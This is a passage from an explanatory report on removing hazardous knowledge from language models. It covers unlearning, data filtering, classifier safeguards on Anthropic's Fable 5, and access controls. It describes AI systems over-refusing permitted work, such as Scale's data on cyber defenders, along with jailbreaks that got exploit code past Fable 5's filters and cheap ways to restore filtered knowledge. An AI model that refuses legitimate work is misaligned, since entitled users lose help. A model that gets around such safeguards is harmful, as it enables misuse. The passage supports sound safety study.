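If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 20, RMU pushes the representation of every hazardous text towards (12, 16), whatever the text is about, so later layers receive almost no information about its content. Circuit breakers are similar, but they only turn a representation away from its original direction, without setting a target for it.

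Maximum-entropy unlearning (MaxEnt), the method that Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM, changes the model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_{i} p_i\log p_i$$

MaxEnt raises the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text towards the maximum, while a second loss keeps its predictions on the retained text as they were. With a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, a fairly confident prediction of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of about 0.94, and an even spread of 0.25 each has the maximum, about 1.39. Pushing down the probability of hazardous text has no such stopping point, since a probability can always become smaller.

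Both unlearning methods also disturb ordinary knowledge, because a paper on altering a virus consists largely of ordinary English, statistics and biology. Only the retain set protects the knowledge that should stay. If it contains encyclopaedia articles but no harmless virology, nothing in the training directly prevents harmless virology from being removed along with the hazardous kind.

### Harmful and harmless uses of the same idea

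Most tests of unlearning can't detect this, because their forget and retain sets are largely unrelated. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark in which the two sets cover the same 68 concepts. It contains 2,583 pairs of one harmful and one harmless example. Cybersecurity is the largest concept with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) with 219. They took harmful prompts and responses from an existing collection and had a language model write a harmless counterpart for each, with the same concept and a similar length and level of detail.

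Kale and Harris first fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to unlearn only the harmful half. The table shows the results for a version of basic unlearning that also trained on the harmless half to protect it. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely the model's continuation of an example matches the original wording. If unlearning works, they should fall for harmful examples and stay high for harmless ones.

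| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (3B) | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Unlearning removed the harmless examples almost as completely as the harmful ones. After unlearning, the three Qwen models' answers to direct questions about harmless uses matched the reference answers less well than before any fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.39 originally, 0.68 after fine-tuning and 0.12 after unlearning.

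This is the bluntest of the four methods Kale and Harris tested, and the scores measure similar wording, not correct content. But none of the four, which included RMU, separated harmful from harmless uses nearly as well as a model trained only on the harmless half. They also found that the degree of separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. If so, better algorithms alone may not solve the problem, because harmful and harmless uses are harder to separate for some concepts than for others.

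The models in the experiment learned the harmful responses in a short round of fine-tuning just before they had to forget them, whereas a model learns virology during its main training. This difference matters because knowledge from the main training has had much longer to become entangled with everything else the model learned.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the harmless uses mathematically. The method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model and records the activations *h* that enter certain layers. It then finds the few directions that account for most of these activations and puts them in the columns of a matrix *V*. The projection

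$$P=I-VV^{T}$$

deletes those directions from any activation and keeps the rest. Unlearning may change a layer's parameters *W* only by an amount of the form $\Delta W P$. For an activation that lies entirely within the protected directions, $Ph=0$, so the change has no effect on it.

Suppose the harmless activations all point along (1, 0). The projection then turns any activation (*a*, *b*) into (0, *b*). If a hazardous question produces (3, 1), unlearning can act only on the second component, 1. The method can therefore do less about hazardous questions that closely resemble the protected ones.

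In the layers that Ronchetti changed, 8% of the dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in harmless activations, which left more room than one might expect to change the model without disturbing those activations much. Qwen3.5, a 4-billion-parameter model, went from complying with 22.5% of harmful requests to 3.9%, and its accuracy on the matching harmless questions stayed at 100%. On Gemma 3, a model of similar size, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

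A second version of the method edits the parameters in a single calculation, without training. It kept accuracy on the harmless questions at 99.6% or more but removed much less hazardous knowledge. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Gemma's score fell by only two points, to 39.1%, and another model, Granite, fell by about seven, to 31.5%. Gemma lost about an eighth of its above-chance score, and Granite lost about half. The method seems to spare harmless knowledge of the kind it was shown, but on some models it does so by leaving most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

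### A subject that comes apart cleanly

Entanglement is worse in some areas than in others. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained some on all known types of protein and others without viral proteins.

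At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by roughly 0.4. At every size, the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. The models also predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored on how well their rankings agreed with laboratory measurements. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

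These models evidently learn little about other proteins from viral ones. Protein sequences also have much cleaner labels than text, because each sequence comes from a known organism, while a web page about food poisoning may mix virology, cooking and law.

The filter also removed hazardous knowledge unevenly, which an average doesn't show. In the largest model, the average score for predicting mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, but the score fell by 0.342 for one family of viruses and by only 0.018 for another. A single family accounted for about three-quarters of the measured damage to the prediction of viral sequences. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the filter had weakened the model on viruses in general.

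### Which removals last

Filtering withstands later fine-tuning better than unlearning does. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breakers initially suppressed hazardous biology about as well as filtering. But further training on encyclopaedia articles with no hazardous content quickly undid the circuit breakers, while it had no effect on the filtered models. When the further training did use hazardous biology, the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breakers.

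Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They measured how much medical text a 1.8-billion-parameter model had to be trained on to return to the unfiltered model's loss. A model treated with RMU needed a thirteenth as much text as one with token removal, and two-thirds as much as one with document filtering. RMU initially looked the most thorough because its loss on medical text was about three times that of token removal, but most of that gap disappeared within a few training steps. A high loss straight after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

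MaxEnt didn't last either in Roland and colleagues' experiments. Ronchetti reports that both versions of his method resisted recovery over 100 steps of fine-tuning, a short test compared with 10,000 steps, while ordinary unlearning lost half its effect within 30.

Even filtering is a modest obstacle in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much and that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands. They think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had such a dataset could reverse the filtering with less than $100 of computing.

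Their own filtered protein models were no more durable. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but even at 3 billion parameters took less than $80 of computing time. The restored models became slightly worse at other proteins, and at 650 million parameters that loss was larger than any caused by the filtering.

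## Could harmful help still come from permitted topics?

Removing hazardous virology from a model doesn't prove that the model is safe, even if nobody manages to restore it, because people might still be able to do serious harm with the remaining topics. Harm often depends on what a person means to do with information or what they combine it with, and a list of topics describes neither. O'Brien and colleagues accept that harm depends on context and that attempts to define acceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, but they didn't try to solve this in their filtering experiments.

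### Misuse that needs no hazardous subject

An assistant limited to banking could still help a fraudster impersonate a bank. When a bank notices a suspicious payment, it writes to the customer, explains the problem and asks for a reply. The fraudster wants to send much the same letter. Writing it takes clear prose and some familiarity with how banks address their customers, and the assistant can provide both. Blocking virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics wouldn't make the letter any harder to write.

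Targeted persuasion is similar. A health service that encourages parents to vaccinate their children and a campaign that frightens parents with false claims both need to know what parents worry about. They differ in their aims and in whether their messages are true, but a request for help with the writing may not show either.

Filtering the training data may not prevent this kind of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the Maini study and found that the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

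They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its documents. It seems not to work for tendencies, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request, because these need no precise knowledge. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the experiments weren't designed to measure fraud. But fraud fits it well, since a model can learn to write a convincing letter from almost any collection of letters.

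Topic limits don't prevent misuse in general, because permitted topics can still be used for harm. This objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the limits prevent misuse that requires rare expertise. Many people can write a convincing letter, so a model mostly helps a fraudster work faster and send more letters. Few people know how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so a model could give an attacker knowledge they lack.

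People can still divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which harmful aims are spread over incomplete fragments.

### The mosaic theory

Governments dealt with harmful combinations of information long before language models existed. Under the mosaic theory in American secrecy law, individually harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when someone puts them together.

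A classic statement of this idea comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The government refused to confirm or deny this. The plaintiffs argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods, and the court called this argument naive.

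Suppose a foreign organisation had written to several of the plaintiffs by different routes. If it learned whose messages the agency had collected and whose it had missed, it could work out which routes the agency was monitoring. The court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" and ruled that the agency didn't have to answer, even about a programme that was already partly public.

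The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed a relationship that the separate items did not, and if that relationship met the order's standards for secrecy. Those standards required an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there was significant doubt, the information was to stay unclassified.

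A topic list permits or blocks each subject separately. Judging combinations of subjects instead would be a very large task. The 57 subjects of the MMLU exam form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three, and most dangerous combinations, if any exist, would involve particular facts within the subjects.

The mosaic theory can justify withholding almost anything, which is a serious weakness. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers it uncontroversial as a fact about the world but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, told WNYC Studios in 2005 that the reasoning could extend to "pretty much anything". He added that it is nearly impossible to rebut, because the government only has to say that unknown adversaries might use the information in some unknown way.

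Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public instead of considering each one. The court accepted this even though it said it could not see the mosaic itself. Pozen knew of only one public-records case in which the theory had failed, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter wanted summary statistics on searches that the FBI could carry out without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries would adapt to the pattern, but the court did its own analysis and ordered the release.

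The government has used the theory more often since the attacks of September 2001, according to Just Security. *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2019) concerned the FBI's own records about its possible use of the theory. The court found that the FBI had not sufficiently explained how it handled the request, so it did not rule on the theory's merits.

The same weakness would affect a topic limit based on mosaic reasoning. The answer to the kitchen question describes what norovirus withstands and which chemicals destroy it. Someone determined to find a mosaic could treat that answer as one piece and withhold advice that every restaurant needs. The theory is a good reason to doubt that any list of blocked topics is complete, but a developer can't use it to decide what to add. That requires testing whether a model can combine the pieces.

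### Inferring a withheld fact from scattered hints

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran such a test with harmless facts. They were concerned that a developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave indirect evidence for it in other documents.

Each experiment by Treutlein and colleagues starts with a hidden fact *z*. They generate training documents that depend on *z* but never state it, and fine-tune a model on them. They then ask questions that the model can answer well only if it has worked out *z*. The training documents don't appear in the prompt, and the model doesn't write out any reasoning. They call the ability to work out *z* in this way inductive out-of-context reasoning.

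In one experiment, researchers gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually leaves only one. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added random errors to the distances.

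Ten models trained in this way named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the fine-tuning documents never mentioned food. The other experiments had mixed results:

| Hidden fact | Training examples | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Individual coin flips | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities revealed the right coin in 22 of 24 cases |
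| The rule of a function, such as *x* + 14 | Inputs and outputs | Correct definitions for most simple functions, difficulty with more complex ones |
| Which two of five unnamed functions produced the data | Inputs and outputs | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables are odd or even | Average probability of 80% for the right value |

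The models were weak at combining two things they had inferred. Treutlein and colleagues gave them training examples of combinations for eight functions and tested them on the rest. The models beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often fail to join two facts even when they know both.

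GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, again without written reasoning. So the models probably inferred the hidden facts during fine-tuning, where nobody can read the inference. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers tried with both.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that 2024 models were unlikely to show this ability where it mattered for safety, because that would require much more complex reasoning. Their experiments also used training sets with thousands of examples about a few hidden facts and no irrelevant text. Hints about a hazardous fact would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents.

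The cities test is also easier than rediscovering removed science because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to recognise it from the distances. A closer parallel would be a model that had never learned that Paris existed. Recognition doesn't explain every success, though, since models also did well with less familiar functions such as *x* + 883.

Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that some models fine-tuned only to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples, and notes that they learn more from sources that have proved reliable. Neither study tested whether a model could recover removed knowledge of a scientific subject.

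Such a test would need careful scoring, because a higher score alone wouldn't prove that a model had rediscovered anything. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false texts about hazardous biology, expecting the models to do worse on questions about it, but scores often rose. False texts can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

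### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model doesn't have to infer a missing fact if the user provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in their collection on hazardous biology. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The model being tested received only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

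Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well on the open-book test. Filtering had kept the information out of their parameters but hadn't affected their ability to read it. Circuit breakers, which scramble a model's representation of hazardous text, made models worse at finding the answer even when the text they were given contained it. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and supplied the abstracts, all the defences failed.

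This matters most for models with search tools, which can look up what they were never taught. If the hazardous information is easy to find online, filtering prevents little. O'Brien and colleagues respond that in such cases the model probably adds little, because the person could search for the information directly.

That is only partly convincing, because a person who can search for papers may still be unable to choose the right one or understand it, and a model might help with both. The open-book test doesn't show how well a filtered model would do this, because each question was meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. Explaining a difficult paper or combining a dozen of them takes much more background knowledge. Rathi and Radford's small filtered models were worse at telling two kinds of medical text apart, which gives some reason to expect that a model without knowledge of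 a subject would struggle to explain it.

The ability to use supplied text can also help legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else. This could also give a vaccine laboratory access without a removable module. Withholding the database wouldn't restrict a model that anyone can download, because users could connect that model to any database they had.

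### When a model can work out what is missing

GRAM is a method that puts sensitive subjects into removable modules. In an online post about it, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues address whether removing knowledge is still useful once models can rederive it. They note that the question applies equally to data filtering. In their example, a user gives an advanced model a huge amount of virology so that it can derive dangerous instructions.

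They argue that removing the knowledge would still help, because the developer of a closed model can monitor what users supply and intervene before the model gives a dangerous answer. The attacker would also have to pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens of virology, which would be unnecessary if the knowledge had been left in. On this view, removal is never worse for safety and usually makes misuse more expensive.

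The reply is strongest when an attacker needs knowledge of a whole field. Roland and colleagues used about 40 million tokens of virology papers in their main experiment, and a user who tried to supply close to that much would be conspicuous. The reply is weaker when only one fact is missing, because an abstract containing it would be only a few hundred words long and take almost no compute to process.

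Monitoring also works only if the provider can recognise the dangerous material. A stack of virology papers is easy to spot, but harmless-looking pieces from permitted topics are much harder, and a provider that flagged every piece that might be combined with others to cause harm would block many ordinary users. The provider can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, so the only remaining obstacle to misuse is the effort of finding and supplying the material.

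Better models weaken the reply because they can probably do more with fewer hints. The attacker then has to find and pay for less, which also leaves the provider less to notice. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues is some evidence for this, although they caution that the two models may have differed in more than size. Roland and colleagues found that removal had a larger effect in bigger models, but this doesn't resolve the question because they never asked a model to work out the removed knowledge by reasoning.

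Even a very capable model couldn't reliably deduce some of the removed knowledge. Somebody had to measure how long norovirus survives on a steel worktop, and a model can't work out the figure from general chemistry with much confidence. But it may well deduce that a chemical that damages proteins could damage a virus with a protein shell. Removal should therefore last longer for experimental results than for conclusions that follow from widely taught principles, provided the results don't appear elsewhere in the training data or in a search.

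The post mentions models that might keep learning after release, but its answer covers only material in the prompt. If a model's parameters were updated with what users taught it, an attacker might need to teach it a removed subject only once. Later requests could be short and contain nothing suspicious, so the provider would have to check what the model had learned as well as what users were asking.

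## What has happened where companies restricted whole subjects?

AI companies already use filters to check what users ask. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general assistant whose filters kept it from answering most questions about biology and chemistry and many about cybersecurity. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, these filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Fable was a blocked-topic design on a very large scale, and the people who discovered what it blocked were mostly ordinary users.

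### What Fable 5 would not answer

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the main safeguard as a set of separate classifiers that screen for restricted subjects and possible misuse. When a classifier fired, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 kept all its knowledge of the restricted subjects.

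The cybersecurity classifiers covered exploiting software vulnerabilities and other steps in an attack, such as reconnaissance. Another group of classifiers targeted distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model.

The biggest change was in biology. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell in a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

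Anthropic had Fable 5 hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, even though the company expected some of them to be harmless. La Opinión's *Claude Fable 5 no responderá preguntas de biología básica* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the system would err on the side of caution.

Asking "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after the launch, although Understanding AI reports that the question soon worked normally. One user had trouble with a blog post that mentioned cybersecurity only in passing. In early July, NDTV Profit (2026) collected complaints about questions on how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, what mitochondria do, and which problems in cancer research remain unsolved. The notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and warned that they might flag safe, routine work.

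These complaints come mostly from screenshots on social media, which show that the classifiers made elementary mistakes but not how often. Being switched to Opus 4.8 is also much milder than being refused. The restaurant owner's norovirus question would probably have triggered the switch, but Opus 4.8 would probably have answered it well because the advice is ordinary. The gap between the two models matters more for someone doing advanced research.

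The switch also applies to the whole response, so a biologist with a difficult statistics question could lose Fable 5's help because the data came from a pathogen.

Users could see that switch, but Anthropic had planned a hidden limit for requests about developing advanced AI models. Fable 5 would answer them less effectively without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After fierce criticism, the company replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch within about a day. Users who see a notice can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere, which they would have no reason to do if they didn't know the answer had been deliberately weakened.

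### Why Anthropic blocked questions it thought harmless

Harmful and harmless requests can look almost identical, and people who want to misuse a model try to make their requests look innocent. Anthropic therefore set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company calls this allowance a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

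A developer can create such a margin by lowering the classifier's cut-off. If an attacker rewords a request until its score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, a cut-off of 0.5 lets it through, but a cut-off of 0.2 still blocks it. The lower cut-off also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a partial success. Many jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards, unlock only one behaviour. If that behaviour lies inside the margin, it is unlikely to be dangerous.

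The early test results were good. Anthropic reported that an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of the harmful ones. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets someone use the model as though it had no safeguards. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. These tests measured resistance to known and attempted attacks, and nobody has published a count of real attacks that the restrictions stopped.

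The system's first public test came within three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and restored Fable 5 on July 1.

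Anthropic said the method had exposed no dangerous ability specific to Fable 5. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

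If that account is right, the new classifier added very little protection relative to the inconvenience it caused programmers. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could already do the task. A stronger argument for the classifier is that it provides a safety margin, because a technique that gets a model to do routine defensive work today might, with further refinement, get it to do something worse. The tests Anthropic describes don't measure that possibility.

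### What changed after the complaints

Anthropic rewrote the biology rules over the following weeks. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on August 7, 2026, the company said it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while Anthropic refined the classifier, which would have kept the model from users in every other field.

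A classifier of this kind learns from examples that follow a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The company consulted internal and external experts, revised the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on them. In its tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%, so users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology.

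The new filter is still meant to catch both harmful requests and dual-use research. If it does so about as well as the original, that figure implies that roughly 85 of every 100 earlier biology switches involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally flags harmful and dual-use content, but it doesn't report how many harmful requests either version missed, so the improvement in usefulness is easier to judge than any loss of safety.

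Even with careful rules, Fable 5 still passed requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Harmless and harmful work in these fields can require the same steps. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom.

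Even a narrow filter can catch that kind of work. In the online discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a user reported in May 2026, before Fable 5 existed, that a Claude model answered questions about the virus itself but that its filters paused the chat when the subject turned to developing a vaccine. This is one unverified anecdote, but it fits Anthropic's own rules, which allow general knowledge of a virus but block practical work on it.

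The cybersecurity limits loosened too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, about the version released in September 2026, reports that the newest safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop ways to exploit them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

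The changes suggest that much of the harm to ordinary answers came from deciding too hastily which questions to restrict, and that better rules could undo it. Specialists, however, were harmed because their work lay inside the subjects that Anthropic meant to restrict.

### When defenders sound like attackers

Cybersecurity specialists had run into this problem before Fable 5. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against attacks by professionals. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so any refusal was an over-refusal, researchers' term for declining or blocking a harmless request.

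Outright refusals made up 12.2% of the interactions, or about 290. Answers too vague to act on would raise the total, but the main figure excludes them. The rate varied enormously with the task:

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
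| Log analysis (reading records of a system's activity) | 0% |

Requests were 2.72 times as likely to be refused when they contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". Server administrators all use shells, so "shell" is a poor sign of an attack. Log analysis needs few of these words, and Campbell considers this the main reason for the contrast.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. People who analyse malware use attack vocabulary more often than people who read logs, and they also ask for riskier things. A cleaner test would keep each task the same and change only the wording.

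Scale's researchers also took refused requests that mentioned authorization, for example that the user was on the defending team, and rewrote them without it. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Mentioning authorization apparently made refusals more likely, perhaps because people rarely mention permission when they ask for something safe. Describing damage already under way made refusals slightly less likely, but this effect disappeared when the request also contained attack vocabulary or claims of authorization.

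Campbell doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell from the account whether current models behave the same way or whether one model produced most of the refusals. Students in a contest may also phrase requests differently from professional security teams. The data includes no attackers, so it can't be used to estimate how much misuse the same caution prevented.

Campbell argues that defenders are at a disadvantage because attackers face no equivalent constraint. This is true of attackers who use their own tools or an unrestricted model. An attacker using the same assistant meets the same refusals unless they can avoid the words that trigger them, which is probably easier for someone with time to experiment than for a defender whose server has just gone down.

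### How many harmless requests for each harmful one

AI companies report error rates for their filters well below this 12.2% refusal rate, mainly because they usually count errors over all their traffic, most of which has nothing to do with a restricted subject. For example, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a figure of about 0.5% of queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of Anthropic filters (Sharma et al., 2025).

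Even 0.5% produces many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the filter's recall (the share of those it catches), and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The filter's precision is then

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 50 requests in a million are harmful and the filter blocks 90% of them, or 45. If it also blocks 0.5% of the other 999,950, that adds about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 111 for every harmful one it stops.

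The result is less favourable with the figure reported for Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that the model's safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate were the full 5%, the filters would flag 50,000 sessions in every million. With the same 50 harmful cases and the same 90% caught, 45 of the flagged sessions would be harmful and 49,955 would be harmless. The table compares these two cases with a filter that makes as many correct blocks as mistaken ones.

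| Share flagged, and where it comes from | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of harmless requests, cited for earlier filters | 45 | about 5,000 | 0.9% |
| 5% of all sessions, the upper limit for Fable 5 at launch | 45 | about 50,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.0045% of harmless requests, for an even split | 45 | 45 | 50% |

The second row probably overstates the number of mistakes, because the true rate was below 5% and some flagged sessions contained dual-use research that Anthropic intended to block even from well-meaning users. A session can also contain many requests, so the second row's rate isn't directly comparable with the first's. The results also depend on the assumption of 50 harmful cases in a million, which no published figure supports. If there were 500, the first filter would block 450 of them along with the same 5,000 harmless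 requests, and about 8% of its blocks would be correct.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. Wybitul estimates, from data on how people use Anthropic's models, that about 0.85% of queries, or 8,500 in a million, concern pathogens. If all 5,000 mistakes in the first example fell on those queries, the filter would wrongly block 59% of them while its overall error rate remained at 0.5%. A real filter would spread its mistakes more widely, but most would still affect people whose questions are in or near the restricted subject. Nearly everything Scale's defenders asked, for example, was close to the boundary.

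A filter may still be worthwhile despite these figures. If one blocked request in a hundred would otherwise have contributed to a deadly epidemic, preventing that would easily justify giving 111 people a slightly weaker answer. Switching people to another model harms them less than refusing outright, which makes a broad filter much easier to defend.

The benefit also depends on what happens after a block, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of being caught, someone who made ten attempts would get at least one answer about 65% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts by one person are rarely independent, and a provider can suspend an account after several suspicious requests. A harmless user is more likely than an attacker to give up after being blocked.

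OpenAI seems to have accepted more risk in order to block fewer researchers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often because refusals could obstruct health researchers. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The report doesn't establish that anyone acted on an answer, but it illustrates how reducing mistaken refusals can let more dangerous requests through.

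### Opening a subject to verified users

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Wybitul argues that for some questions no cut-off can be right, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system need to know this.

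A model can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the user wrote that too and may have made it up. Wybitul proposes using evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, a link to an institution or a government certificate. Such evidence also addresses a problem in Scale's study, where claims of permission in the prompt increased refusals. Campbell likewise recommends handling authorization as a separate signal instead of as more text for the model to interpret.

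In the first step of Wybitul's system, experts divide a sensitive field into content categories by risk. A list of dangerous organisms would be too coarse, because knowledge about one organism ranges from textbook facts to methods of growing it. For a dangerous pathogen, experts might separately rate knowledge of how to obtain, cultivate and purify it, and of how to operate the specialised equipment. For each kind of knowledge, they would estimate how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes.

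Next, the provider assigns a check to each category. In the pathogen biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone. Users must prove their identity to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and must have a biosafety certificate to get detailed knowledge of viral surface proteins. According to Wybitul, existing services can verify an identity for a one-time cost of under $2.

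A classifier determines whether each answer the model produces belongs to a restricted category, and the system checks whether the user has the right credential. If the user lacks it, the system can show them which check to complete. In borderline cases, it could answer but keep a more detailed record, or send the answer for further review. Separate filters, separately trained models or removable modules could each enforce the categories.

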